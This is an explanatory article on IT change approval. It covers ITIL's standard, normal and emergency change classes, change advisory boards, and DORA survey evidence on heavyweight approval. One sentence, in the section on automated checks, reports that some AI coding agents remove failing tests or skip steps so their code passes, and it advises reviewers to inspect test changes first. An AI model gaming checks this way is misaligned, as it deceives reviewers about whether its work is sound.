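# Change advisory boards, ITIL change classes and the evidence on heavyweight approval

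## What a change is and why organisations approve it

In IT management, a change is any addition, modification or removal that could affect a live IT service. Examples include a new line of code, an altered configuration setting and a replaced network router. Many organisations have a change management process, in which a person, a group or an automated check must authorise a change before it reaches users. The idea dates back to at least 1980, when an IBM management manual described change control as controlling finished work as it moves from projects into production.

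Organisations disagree about who should authorise changes. Many have a change advisory board (CAB), a group drawn mostly from outside the team making the change, which assesses proposals and either advises on approval or decides it. ITIL, a widely used handbook of IT management, sorts changes into standard, normal and emergency classes so that scrutiny can match risk. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys how organisations build and run software, is sceptical of the boards. Its guide *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery, and that the surveys found no evidence that it lowered the failure rate.

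### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders over £40 instead of £50. A developer creates a branch, which is a separate working copy of the shared code, and changes the number there. The developer then makes a commit, which saves the edit in the project's history with the author's name and the time.

The developer then opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for checks and approval before anyone merges it into the shared code. *About pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes it as a place to discuss work before adding it to the project. Opening the request usually starts automated tests, one of which might place a simulated order for £45 and confirm that delivery is free.

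Once the tests pass and a colleague approves the change, someone merges the branch. Customers see no difference yet, because the shop's servers are still running the old version. Deployment installs the new version, often first in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the service) and then in production, the live service. If something breaks, the team can roll back to the previous version or quickly release a small repair, called a hotfix.

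An organisation can require approval at nearly every step. GitHub offers most of the controls below. *About protected branches* covers the steps up to the merge, and *Deployments and environments* covers the steps after it.

| Step | What happens | Approval an organisation can require |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The developer saves the edit on a branch | Usually none, though a digital signature can verify who made the commit |
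| Pull request | Colleagues read the edit and comment on it | A set number of approving reviews, or approval by the named owner of that part of the code |
| Automated tests | Software builds the new version and tries it out | A pass on every required test |
| Merge | The edit joins the shared code | Approval of the latest revision by someone other than the person who submitted it |
| Deployment | The servers start running the new version | Sign-off by a listed reviewer, a waiting period of up to 30 days, or a go-ahead from a separate change management system |
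| Rollback or hotfix | The team withdraws or repairs the change | Whatever the organisation demands in an emergency, sometimes only afterwards |

Some of these controls cover gaps in the others. A developer could get the £40 edit approved and then add something else to the same pull request, so GitHub lets a team cancel an approval whenever the code changes afterwards. Two edits can also pass their tests separately but break the shop together, so a merge queue retests each edit with those ahead of it. Administrators can bypass the merge rules by default, and a company that wants the rules to apply to everyone has to turn that exemption off.

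A CAB's decision can take effect at deployment. GitHub allows an outside system to hold or release a new version at that point, such as ServiceNow, which many IT departments use to handle change requests. By then the developer has finished the work and may have moved on to something else.

### What approval is for

Approval has at least four purposes, and the £40 edit is enough to tell them apart.

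The most obvious reason to require approval is to prevent failures. A colleague reading the edit may remember that the refunds program still contains the old figure of £50, so customers who return goods will get the wrong sum back. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists catching such defects first among the goals of code review, which also include better code and wider knowledge of it within the team. Reviewers can catch defects only if they understand the code and have time to read it. DORA doubts that members of central boards have that understanding, because they may be too far from a change to see its implications. Even close colleagues are under time pressure. In the paper's survey of developers at a large multinational software company, 47% said that since AI-assisted coding arrived they had more often reviewed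 code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often.

Organisations also require approval to guard against fraud. The developer who lowers the delivery threshold could, in the same edit, add a line that takes 90% off every order from one account. The tests would probably pass, since few people write tests for a fraud they have not thought of. The usual defence is segregation of duties, the rule that no one person controls a change from end to end, so someone other than the author must approve it.

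Separation of duties is much older than software. The glossary entry *SoD*, from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of payroll, where whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. According to NIST's security control on the subject, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives it in *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, separating duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", but two colleagues who agree to cheat can approve each other's work. Financial regulators still expect the separation. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, guidance on an EU law unrelated to the DORA research programme, Malta's regulator asks firms to keep approvers apart from implementers.

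Approval also coordinates people. The shop's customer service staff need to know about the new threshold before callers ask about it, and the warehouse may be planning to replace its own software on the same night. Neither problem is visible in the code, but a board that sees every team's plans is well placed to notice both. DORA doubts the value of boards for inspecting changes, but would keep them to notify teams, coordinate their work and decide trade-offs between business risk and speed to market.

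Finally, approval leaves a record. Months later, an auditor will want evidence that somebody with the authority agreed to the £40 threshold. A pull request provides much of this evidence as a by-product. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists recording why a change was made, and who proposed and approved it, among the roles of a pull request.

An approval process can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. One developer told Newman and colleagues that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", approving pull requests as a formality. Such an approval catches no defects, but it leaves a tidy record and may satisfy an auditor who checks only that a second name is there. A review can also catch defects without leaving a record, because some developers now examine changes in a conversation with an AI tool, which may leave no comments on the pull request. The analytics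 vendor Faros AI reported that pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3% between organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use. Treude and Baltes point out that this figure could keep rising even if people reviewed every change, because Faros computes it from pull-request records. Whether approval works therefore depends on its purpose, and evidence about failure rates cannot settle whether a control against fraud is worth keeping.

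### Outsiders, colleagues and machines

External approval means approval by someone outside the team that made the change, such as a CAB or a senior manager. A heavyweight process is a formal one that requires external approval before a change goes live. In peer review, another member of the same team examines and approves the change before it is merged. Newman and colleagues trace peer review to code inspection, an older practice in which participants with assigned roles went through code together in structured meetings. Peer review began as a less formal substitute for these inspections.

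Both put a second person between the author and the live service, which is all that segregation of duties requires in its basic form. DORA therefore recommends using peer review to meet the requirement, with comments and approvals stored in the team's development platform as evidence. A close colleague knows the code better than a board member does, but is somewhat less independent and has more reason to be lenient, particularly when the same two people review each other's work every day.

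Automated checks involve no second person. They apply the same test to every change, usually within minutes, but they detect only the problems that someone has written them to detect. A test can confirm that a £45 order ships free, but not that £40 was a sensible threshold. An author with access to the tests can also weaken them, so automated checks are a sound control only if the author of a change cannot do this unnoticed. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some AI agents, when their code fails a test, remove the test or skip the step. It advises reviewers to look at changes to the tests before they read anything else.

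### Measuring delivery

Most of the evidence on approval uses four measures that DORA made standard. Harvey gives the current definitions in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, and the shop can provide some numbers.

Deployment frequency is how often a team puts changes into production. If the shop's team deployed 20 times in four weeks, its frequency is five a week. Lead time runs from committing a code change to running it in production. The developer committed the £40 edit at 10:00 on Monday and it went live at 16:00 on Tuesday, a lead time of 30 hours. For perhaps 26 of those hours, the edit was waiting for a reviewer and then for permission to deploy. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a fix, a rollback or other intervention. Two of the 20 deployments caused such failures, a rate of 10%. Restore time is how long it takes to recover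 service after a failure. The team rolled one deployment back in 20 minutes and took 100 minutes to repair the other, an average of an hour.

The change failure rate counts deployments, not individual changes, so it depends partly on how a team groups its changes. Suppose the same team had saved up the same work and released it in four weekly batches, with the two faulty edits in different weeks. Two of the four deployments would have failed, a rate of 50%, although the code contained the same mistakes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) makes the general point that a measure of this kind can improve just because its denominator grew. An approval process that pushes teams into larger, less frequent releases can therefore raise their failure rate without making the code worse, and each failed release will contain more changes to search through.

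DORA has since revised its measures. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) recounts that in 2023 DORA renamed restore time "failed deployment recovery time" and limited it to failures caused by a change to production. The older measure also included events such as a data centre outage, which may be unrelated to how a team releases software. In 2024 DORA added a fifth measure, the deployment rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a production incident. If three of the shop's 20 deployments were such repairs, the rate is 15%. It captures defects that do not cause an immediate breakdown. Studies from before 2023 use the older restore time, so their recovery figures are not strictly comparable with recent ones.

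Approval affects lead time more directly than any other measure, and the delay grows faster than the workload. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from request to decision is one divided by the difference between the reviewer's capacity and the rate of arrivals. A reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives eight will take half a day on average to answer. If nine and a half arrive each day, the average rises to two days, so increasing the workload by less than a fifth quadruples the delay. Alenezi found the same pattern in a simulation of an eight-developer team. When AI-generated code increased the number of changes, lead time fell by 13% where reviewers had time to spare and rose elsewhere, sharply once they had none.

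### Coding agents and the queue

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and submits code changes with little step-by-step human direction. If asked to make delivery free above £40, it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, corrects what fails and opens a pull request. GitHub observed in May 2026 that one developer can start a dozen such sessions in a morning, while the capacity of human reviewers has not grown to match. Agents created 17 million pull requests on GitHub that March, according to an interview with its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, on the podcast *AI & I*. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's records of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests while the time spent in review rose by 91%. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up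 with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Segregation of duties adds to reviewers' load. Under GitHub's rules in May 2026 for Copilot, its own coding agent, a developer who asked for a change could approve the resulting pull request, but that approval did not count towards the number required, so the change still had to wait for somebody else's approval.

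## ITIL's standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL divides changes into standard, normal and emergency classes. Standard changes are low-risk, repeatable and authorised in advance. They need no new decision, which shortens the approval queue. Emergency changes also avoid the ordinary queue, because a broken service must be fixed quickly. All other changes are normal, and each needs its own decision.

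### How the three classes took shape

ITIL began in the 1980s as a project of the UK government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency (CCTA), which wanted a set of good practices for running computer systems. A team of about a dozen people, led by John Stewart, compiled the practices. According to *ITIL evolution*, a history by the software vendor ManageEngine, the team recorded what successful organisations already did rather than looking for new ideas. The first five ITIL books came out in 1989. In November of that year, Stationery Office Books published *Change Management*, a 54-page volume on the subject.

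All three classes existed by version 2, around 2000. *Service Support*, the version 2 book that covers change, describes a standard change as a fairly common one that follows an established path, with authority "effectively given in advance". It has a separate procedure for what it calls urgent changes, and its checklist for auditors includes a sample of "normal, urgent and standard Changes".

Version 3, published in 2007, almost certainly introduced the present names. The website Continuous Delivery (2010) listed standard, normal and emergency changes with page references to version 3's book on the subject, a year before that book's second edition came out. IBM's software manual *Process variations based on Change type* credits the three types to version 3, which is right for the names, but the scheme itself is older.

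*ITIL Service Transition* (second edition, TSO, 2011) has the definitions that most organisations still use. A standard change is pre-authorised, low in risk and relatively common, and follows a set procedure. An emergency change must happen as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident or install a security patch. A normal change is any other change.

ITIL 4 followed in 2019. It first renamed change management "change control", then "change enablement" after practitioners objected to the word "control". The current edition is ITIL (Version 5), whose introductory certificate has been available since 12 February 2026, according to itcko's *ITIL v5*. Jouravlev and Griffith, two of the edition's architects, describe it as "evolution rather than revolution" in *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*. An unofficial summary, ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, lists the same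 three classes and describes the risk of a normal change as unknown, medium or high, so a change nobody has assessed yet is normal by default.

### Older schemes

The US military had lighter approval for small changes and faster approval for urgent ones before the first ITIL book, though graded approval is now closely associated with ITIL. MIL-STD-480, first issued by the Department of Defense in 1968, divides engineering changes into two classes. A class I change affects something the contract fixes, such as performance, safety, price or delivery date, and the contractor needs the government's approval before making it. A class II change is a lesser one, such as correcting a drawing or substituting an equivalent material. The contractor can usually go ahead with it, and a government representative checks only that it belongs in class II. The 1988 revision also ranked class I proposals as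 emergency, urgent or routine.

IBM's influence on ITIL was more direct. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Identity management timeline* (2007) calls IBM's management manuals, the "yellow books", key inputs to the original ITIL series. Like IBM's change control, ITIL concentrates on the live service. Under *Service Support*, developers manage day-to-day changes to unfinished programs themselves. For grading changes, however, the military precedent is clearer.

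ITIL's main addition was the standard change, in which an organisation authorises a procedure once and that authorisation covers every later use. Under the military scheme, somebody still has to classify each class II change. Stewart's team set out to record existing practice, so some organisations were probably already authorising procedures in advance, and ITIL's contribution was to name the practice and spread it.

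### Standard changes

To qualify as standard, a change needs a defined trigger, such as a request to the service desk. The tasks must be well known, documented and proven. Authority must be given in advance, and the budget is usually set by then too. The risk is "usually low and always well understood", in the words of TSO's 2011 edition. The comparable list in version 2 had no condition about risk.

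The word "usually" leaves room for a procedure with moderate but familiar risks. Organisations that apply the scheme tend to be stricter. The University of Edinburgh accepts only low-risk candidates, and ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026), the manual for a widely used change-tracking tool, also requires a proven history of success. ITIL's examples are modest: equipment for a new employee, a desk move for one person, or a routine application change to handle seasonal variation. An online shop might treat its yearly update of Christmas delivery dates the same way.

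Every standard change should have a change model, a written procedure for handling changes of that type. The model sets out the steps and their order, who does what, how long each step may take and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Organisations can load it into their change-tracking software, which then enforces the order of the steps. Normal and emergency changes can also have models.

The change authority, meaning the person, group or automated check that can authorise a given type of change, assesses the procedure and risks of a standard change once, before anyone requests it. Each request then opens a record, and the person handling it confirms that the case fits the change model. Under ITIL, someone local should still approve the change, but this can be as simple as a budget holder ordering software from an approved list or an engineer deciding to replace a faulty printer. The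 model also sets the timing. Staff record every instance, and managers can review a sample when many are alike.

### Normal changes

A normal change starts with a request for change, a formal proposal that can come from IT or a business unit. It describes the change, the reason for it, the effect of not making it, the risks, and how to undo it. The change manager, who runs the process, returns requests that are impractical, incomplete or repeats of earlier ones, and the requester can appeal.

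Assessment then covers seven questions, which ITIL calls the seven Rs: who raised the change, the reason for it, the return they expect, the risks, the resources required, who is responsible for building, testing and installing it, and its relationship to other changes. Many organisations then place the change on a two-by-two grid showing the impact and probability of any damage. Risk category 1 is high impact and high probability, category 2 is high impact and low probability, category 3 is low impact and high probability, and category 4 is low on both.

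The grid does not determine how much risk is acceptable. TSO's book describes a mobile phone business that wanted a software change. The IT department estimated a 30% risk of failure and refused to release it. The business managers insisted, because few of their own ventures had a 70% chance of success. Under ITIL, the managers were right, because the risk to the business is what matters and the people accountable for the service should be the ones to accept it.

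The level of risk determines who authorises the change. The same book gives an example with five levels and advises each organisation to write its own version.

| Level | Who authorises | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business executive board | High cost or high risk |
| 2 | IT management board or steering group | Affects several services or divisions |
| 3 | CAB or emergency CAB | Affects only a local area or one service group |
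| 4 | Change manager | Low risk |
| 5 | Local staff | Standard change |

The CAB is in the middle of this scale. The most serious changes go above the CAB, and low-risk ones don't have to reach it. If people at a lower level find more risk than they expected, they pass the change up.

The change manager normally chairs the CAB and chooses members to suit the changes on the agenda. They can include customers, managers of the people who use the service, developers, technical specialists, service desk staff and outside suppliers. ITIL suggests inviting the police when a change could disrupt traffic. Different people may join for different items in the same meeting.

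Board members receive the papers in advance and work out how each change would affect their own area. At the meeting, they advise on whether each change should go ahead and when. They also review failed changes, unauthorised changes and the process itself. Some organisations let the board decide, while others treat its view as advice. If members cannot agree, management decides.

A single normal change may need several authorisations. ITIL's example has one before anyone builds and tests the change, and another before it goes live. The book lists seven possible points, from before design work to closure of the record, though few changes need every one. A process can become heavy in this way even when the rule for each step is sensible.

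Once a change is approved, the change manager adds it to a published schedule, avoiding busy periods for the business. Some organisations install changes only in fixed windows. After a set period, the change is reviewed to see whether it met its aims, whether users are content, whether it had side effects and, if the team had to undo it, whether the plan for undoing it worked.

### Emergency changes

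The emergency route is for repairing a fault that is doing serious harm to the business. ITIL treats an urgently needed new feature as a normal change with the highest priority, even if the deadline is real, and does the same with work that has become urgent through poor planning. Organisations evidently find this distinction hard to enforce. The University of Ottawa's *Information Technology (IT) Change Management* (2022) warns staff against using a lack of planning as an excuse to make every change urgent.

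If there is no time to assemble the CAB, a smaller emergency board (ECAB) decides. Version 2 called it the CAB emergency committee. The organisation settles in advance how to choose the board's members, so that whoever is available has the technical knowledge and the authority to speak for the business. IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, an independent summary of version 2, adds that the board needs rules on availability and stand-ins so that it can be reached at night.

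Many emergencies don't need even this board. Server component failures are predictable and the remedy is well understood, so operations staff can have standing authority to replace failed components. That authority doesn't cover correcting software errors. For these, ITIL recommends restoring the last trusted version rather than writing a hurried repair, and restoring it still needs authorisation.

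An emergency change request can be brief, but the board still needs an assessment of the risk, and somebody should test the repair as fully as time allows. ITIL suggests comparing the cost of testing with the cost of failure multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose an outage costs an online shop £500 a minute and a proper test would take 20 minutes, or £10,000. If the untested repair has a one in ten chance of doing another £60,000 of damage, the expected loss is £6,000, so skipping the test is cheaper. If the chance is three in ten, the expected loss is £18,000, so testing is cheaper, provided the test would catch the fault.

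The team installs the repair as soon as it is ready, with technical staff on hand, and gives the service desk as much warning as possible. If repeated attempts fail, it may be better to offer a partial service while the team tests properly. The paperwork can wait until normal working hours, but whoever authorises the change should set a deadline for completing it. The CAB then hears about the change and can recommend further action. *Service Support* also lists a low number of urgent changes as a sign of a healthy process, because they are more disruptive and more likely to fail.

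### Moving between classes

A normal change can become standard when it is repeated. TSO's book allows a simpler model for later deployments of the same change once a team has built and tested it and used its deployment procedure successfully "one or more times". One successful deployment can therefore be enough, though ITIL gives no criteria for requiring more. In practice, somebody writes up the steps and the conditions under which they are safe, and the change authority approves the model.

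The book's section on standard changes contains no rule for withdrawing that status after an incident, but the definitions suggest an answer. If a standard change has just brought down a service, its risk is no longer well understood, so it fails one of the conditions for being standard. The next instance is then a normal change, unless there is an emergency.

A careful organisation would suspend the model at once and assess each case individually until it knew the cause. Somebody might have skipped a step in a sound procedure, or the procedure might never have been safe for large databases, in which case the model needs a new limit. ITIL's definition of a change includes processes and documentation, so the revised model should itself go through approval. This work fits the CAB's standard agenda, which includes failed changes and amendments to the process. But nothing in the scheme makes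 this automatic, and an organisation that wants an incident to trigger a suspension has to write that rule itself.

### One database alteration, three routes

Suppose the online shop keeps a separate database for each country. When a customer looks up past orders by email address, the database has to read every order to find theirs. A developer wants to add an index to the French database. Like the index of a book, it lets the database go straight to the right entries. A single command creates it, but in some systems new orders cannot go through until the index is complete.

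The developer makes the request at 14:30 on a Thursday. The shop holds CAB meetings on Tuesdays at 10:30 and Thursdays at 13:30, the timetable the University of Ottawa proposed. It installs planned changes between 18:00 and 20:00 on Tuesdays and Thursdays, the example slots in *Service Support*. The 15 minutes for the emergency board is an assumption.

| | Standard | Normal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
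| Situation | The same index has gone into several other countries' databases without trouble, and there is an approved model | Nobody at the shop has added this index before | Nobody has added it before, and slow searches have overloaded the database so that customers cannot pay |
| Approver | The change authority, when it approved the model; the database team confirms that this case fits | The CAB | Three members of the emergency board, by phone |
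| Wait for approval | None | 116 hours, until Tuesday's meeting | 15 minutes |
| Work begins | Thursday 18:00 | Tuesday 18:00 | Thursday 14:45 |
| Afterwards | A record, and perhaps a spot check | A review of the results | Full records by Friday, then a report to the CAB |

The command and the code that a reviewer would read are identical in all three cases, so a tool that checked only the code could not tell them apart. The class depends on the organization's experience with the procedure and on the state of the service at the time.

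Most of the wait for a normal change comes from the meeting timetable. The developer missed Thursday's board by an hour and lost almost five days. If requests arrived evenly through a nine-to-five week and the board accepted them until it met, the average wait would be 46 hours. ITIL doesn't require normal changes to wait for a meeting. If the change manager judged the index to be low risk, level 4 of the example scale would allow an answer within the hour. CAB members can also approve changes electronically, and not every member has to approve every change. *Continuous Delivery* argues that a fully compliant authorisation can take seconds if the right people and information are agreed in advance.

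### The belief that every change goes to the board

Many organisations have nevertheless taken ITIL to require CAB approval for every change. St George's, University of London's *IS Change Management Process* (2022) calls the board "the approving body for all Change Requests", although the same page defines standard requests as pre-authorised. Karu (2023), in *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement*, writes that the Change Advisory Board was "often sadly and wrongly morphed into a Change Approval Board". Karu helped revise ITIL's guidance that year, and the article appeared on the site of Axelos, which released ITIL 4.

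ITIL's own books are partly to blame, because *Service Support* calls the CAB "the decision authority" in one passage and "an advisory body only" in another, so a manager could find support for either reading. But the same book says that the change manager can approve minor changes and that most requests are likely to be minor or significant. It reserves formal meetings for very complex, high-risk or high-impact cases, and suggests a regular meeting perhaps every six months, whereas Ottawa's board was to meet about fifty times as often.

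The scheme also pushes changes towards the board. Normal is the class for everything left over, so an organisation that never writes any change models has no standard changes. Every routine alteration then needs individual assessment, and if the CAB is the only change authority, every one goes on its agenda. The 2011 edition advised organisations to identify standard changes early, to avoid needless administration and resistance from staff, and to delegate authorisation as much as possible.

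ITIL 4 responded by making the alternatives to a central board explicit, which brought it close to DORA's advice. Atlassian's *Roles and responsibilities* quotes ITIL 4 as saying that in fast-moving organisations "it is common practice to decentralize change approval", with peer review instead of a central board. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* gives a similar summary, in which a CAB may offer expert advice on high-impact changes, while peer review or automated tests can authorise others.

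The term "change authority" already appears in *Service Support*, which allows the authority to be the service manager or any other nominated person or group. Two popular guides, *What's Changed with Change in ITIL 4?* (Joe the IT Guy) and *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* (ITSM.tools), present it as a new idea that corrected the misreading. ITIL 4 departed from earlier guidance by accepting a colleague's review or a set of automated checks as sufficient authority for a normal change.

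Karu says a team can skip or automate many of the formal steps if it can analyse, schedule and deliver a change with little effect on anyone else. Karu would even allow a one-off change of unknown risk, provided the team works in a controlled environment and any damage would be limited. Under the older definitions, such a change could not be standard because it is new and its risk is not well understood. ITIL 4 allows it to proceed quickly as a normal change because a failure would do little harm. When a change affects other teams or the platforms they share, Karu still wants those teams to coordinate.

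## The State of DevOps surveys and the book Accelerate, 2014 to 2019

DORA's advice against external approval comes from surveys of people who build and run software. Most of them know DevOps, in which developers share responsibility for the live service with operations staff and automate much of the release process. The 2014 and 2019 annual reports and the book *Accelerate*, which pooled the surveys from 2014 to 2017, all found that external approval was associated with slower delivery. Their results on failures are weaker, and their descriptions of those results conflict.

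### The 2014 survey

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* was based on a survey of more than 9,200 people in 110 countries. Puppet Labs, which sold server automation software, ran the survey in December 2013 with the consultancy ThoughtWorks and the publisher IT Revolution Press. The contributors included Nicole Forsgren, a professor of information systems, and the software authors Jez Humble and Gene Kim. Forsgren and Humble later co-founded DORA.

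The team combined deployment frequency, lead time and restore time into one score for IT performance. It had meant to include the change failure rate, but dropped that measure because it did not correlate significantly with the other three.

Organisations that required external approval before deployment scored lower on IT performance, while those that relied on peer review scored higher. The report lists peer-reviewed approval among its top five predictors of IT performance. Teams that needed external approval released changes more slowly and less often. Their restore time was no different, and external approval had only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes", which surprised the researchers. They gave no figures for these results, so a reader cannot tell how many days a board added or how small the negligible effect was. Humble wrote in *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!*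 that boards do "almost nothing to improve stability", and both phrases leave room for a small benefit.

In the same survey, the failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing and version control, which keeps a history of every change so that a team can return to an earlier state. Few engineers would conclude that testing does nothing to prevent failures. High performers reported half the failure rate of everyone else, so the measure was not pure noise, but it was probably too rough to show which practices made the difference. If so, it could not have shown a benefit from change advisory boards either.

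### Four ways of approving changes

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations, collected in four annual surveys. It compares four approval practices. *Chapter 7*, an anonymous reader's notes on that part of the book, lists the results.

| Approval practice | Software delivery performance |
|---|---|
| A manager or board outside the team approves every production change | Lower |
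| Only high-risk changes need approval | No significant correlation |
| Team members review each other's changes | Higher |
| No approval process | Higher |

Yates, in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, quotes the main passage on external approval from *Accelerate*. Organisations that used external approval had longer lead times, deployed less often and recovered more slowly from failures. External approval was not correlated with the change failure rate. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

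That conclusion applies to organisations that send every change to an outside approver, a practice ITIL's books advise against. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes is much closer to ITIL as written, and the survey found no sign that this selective approach either slowed teams down or helped them.

Small company size may explain part of the good result for having no approval process. The sample ranged from start-ups with fewer than five employees to companies with more than 10,000. A very small team can release software without asking anybody, and it probably has less old code to break.

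The book is also inconsistent about boards. Its opening chapter lists the presence of a CAB among the factors that did not predict performance. The next chapter states that boards are negatively correlated with both speed and stability. Both could be true if having a board matters less than how many changes have to go through it, which would fit the result for high-risk changes.

### The 2019 survey

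By 2019 DORA was part of Google Cloud, and its survey for *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) was much smaller, with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA sorted them on the four delivery measures using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar answers. It classed 20% as elite performers, 23% as high, 44% as medium and 12% as low. A typical elite performer deployed several times a day and restored service within an hour. A typical low performer deployed between once a month and once every six months, and took between a week and a month to restore service.

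DORA created two new measures of approval. The first, for heavyweight approval, covered formal processes that required a CAB, a senior manager or another outside body to approve significant changes. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The second covered how well team members understood the approval process. Respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

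DORA did not report how many respondents had heavyweight approval, meaning approval by a board or a senior approver. If half of them did, and if the 2.6 figure is a ratio of probabilities, then about 17% of respondents with heavyweight approval would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the others.

The link between change approval and delivery performance was also among the statistically weaker ones in DORA's model. It passed only the p < 0.05 threshold, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in twenty surveys. Most other links passed p < 0.001, or less than once in a thousand.

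The result for clear processes is partly circular. The survey counted a process as clear only if team members knew the steps from submission to acceptance and felt confident of getting changes approved "in a timely manner". People whose changes go through quickly will naturally feel confident of this, and short lead times are part of the definition of an elite performer. The measure is still useful to an organisation that cannot get rid of its board, because a team can know when the board meets and what it wants to see. DORA advises explaining the existing process better even where nothing else changes.

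### Conflicting accounts of the same evidence

The three publications differ most on stability, which DORA measures by restore time and the change failure rate.

| Source | Speed | Restore time | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet Labs, 2014 | "big negative impact on throughput" | "no impact on restore times" | "negligible effect on reducing failed changes" |
| *Accelerate*, 2018, as Yates quotes it | "negatively correlated with lead time, deployment frequency" | Also "negatively correlated" | "no correlation with change fail rate" |
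| DORA, 2019 | "negative impact on software delivery performance" | No separate result | No evidence of lower rates; earlier research found approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates" |

The 2014 survey found no effect on restore time, while *Accelerate* reported slower recovery under external approval. The book includes the 2014 responses, so the difference must come from the later years. Approval can lengthen an outage because somebody has to approve the repair. ITIL has an emergency route for this reason, but the survey results do not separate organisations with a working emergency route from those without one.

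The last entry in the table uses "negative correlation" loosely. A negative correlation with failure rates literally means that organisations with heavier approval had fewer failures, which would be an argument for CABs. DORA clearly did not mean that, because the sentence comes in a passage about the harm that heavyweight approval does. Forsgren and her co-authors use the phrase just as loosely in *Accelerate*, where they describe longer lead times as a negative correlation with lead time, which would strictly mean shorter ones.

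Even the intended meaning does not fit the evidence. DORA's footnote cites the 2014 report, which found that external approval had a negligible effect on failures. DORA's next paragraph accurately cites the same report as finding no evidence that formal approval lowers failure rates, and the earlier description looks like a mistake. The summary at the front of the 2019 report nevertheless says that heavyweight approval harms both speed and stability.

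The surveys also asked about different things. *Accelerate* found worse performance where outsiders approved all changes and no correlation where only high-risk changes needed approval. DORA's 2019 measure covered approval of "significant changes", which sounds closer to the high-risk group, but the result was clearly negative. Respondents may have understood "significant" to include most of their work, or the different questions and samples could account for the discrepancy. Either way, the figure of 2.6 does not show that reserving the board for risky changes is safe, and it does not describe boards that approve everything.

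### Larger batches

DORA suggests that approval could make failures worse because teams that have to wait for a board save up changes and release them together. A larger release can go wrong in more ways and affects more of the service. In Yates's example, a change that took an hour to write can wait 168 hours for a weekly board.

Suppose each change independently has a 2% chance of containing a fault that breaks the service. A team that releases 20 changes separately can expect 2% of its deployments to fail. If it releases all 20 together, the deployment succeeds only if every change is sound. The chance of that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the combined release has about a 33% chance of failing. The expected number of faults is the same in both cases, 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

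Across 1,000 changes, the effect on the change failure rate is large. The last column applies if the board is effective enough to stop half of the faults.

| | Released singly | Batches of 20 | Batches of 20, with a board that stops half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected faults released | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected failed deployments | 20 | About 17 | About 9 |
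| Change failure rate | 2% | 33% | 18% |

Batching raises the failure rate more than sixteenfold without adding any faults. The number of failed deployments falls slightly, because some batches contain two faults but fail only once. In the last column, the organisation with the board has half as many faults as the team that releases changes singly but nine times its failure rate, so a failure rate counted per deployment can make an effective board look harmful.

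Batching has drawbacks. Finding the faulty change among 20 can take five rounds of testing, even if each round halves the number of suspects. Rolling back the release also withdraws the 19 changes that worked. Larger batches may also introduce more faults because, as Yates points out, reviewers pay less attention as the amount of code grows. If hurried review raised each change's chance of a fault from 2% to 3%, the combined release would fail 46% of the time and the number of faults would rise by half.

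In 2019 DORA tested the hypothesis that more approvals lead to slower processes, larger and less frequent releases, and higher failure rates. It reported that the data supported the hypothesis but published no figures. The evidence on batch size is probably indirect. Forsgren and colleagues explain in *Accelerate* that batch size is hard to compare between teams, so they used deployment frequency instead. That measure does not distinguish a team with little to release from one that saves up its work for larger releases.

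The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Accelerate*'s own results. If external approval leads to larger batches, it should also raise the failure rate per deployment, yet the book found no correlation between approval and failure rates. If both the argument and this finding are right, organisations with external approval had fewer faults per change. Their approvers may have caught some faults, or these organisations may have differed in other ways, such as changing their systems more cautiously. The surveys cannot show which explanation is right.

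### How much the surveys can establish

Each respondent described both the approval process and its results, so someone frustrated with a weekly board may also have described everything else more negatively. In the podcast interview *Feedback Loops* (Forsgren, Humble and Chokshi, 2018), Forsgren said she checked for the bias that can arise when all the data come from surveys. But such checks cannot supply facts that respondents don't have. For example, a developer may never hear about a failure that operations staff fixed overnight.

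The answers on failure rates were also coarse. In 2019 respondents chose from six bands, and the median elite, high and medium performers were all in the best one, 0–15%. A board that cut failures from 14% to 7% would have halved them without changing anybody's answer. In earlier years the results varied widely. The median medium performer reported a failure rate of 31–45% in 2016, worse than the low performers' 16–30%. A year later the medium group was at 0–15% and the low group at 31–45%. Forsgren and colleagues suggested that medium performers in 2016 may have been rebuilding old systems, but they had no firm explanation.

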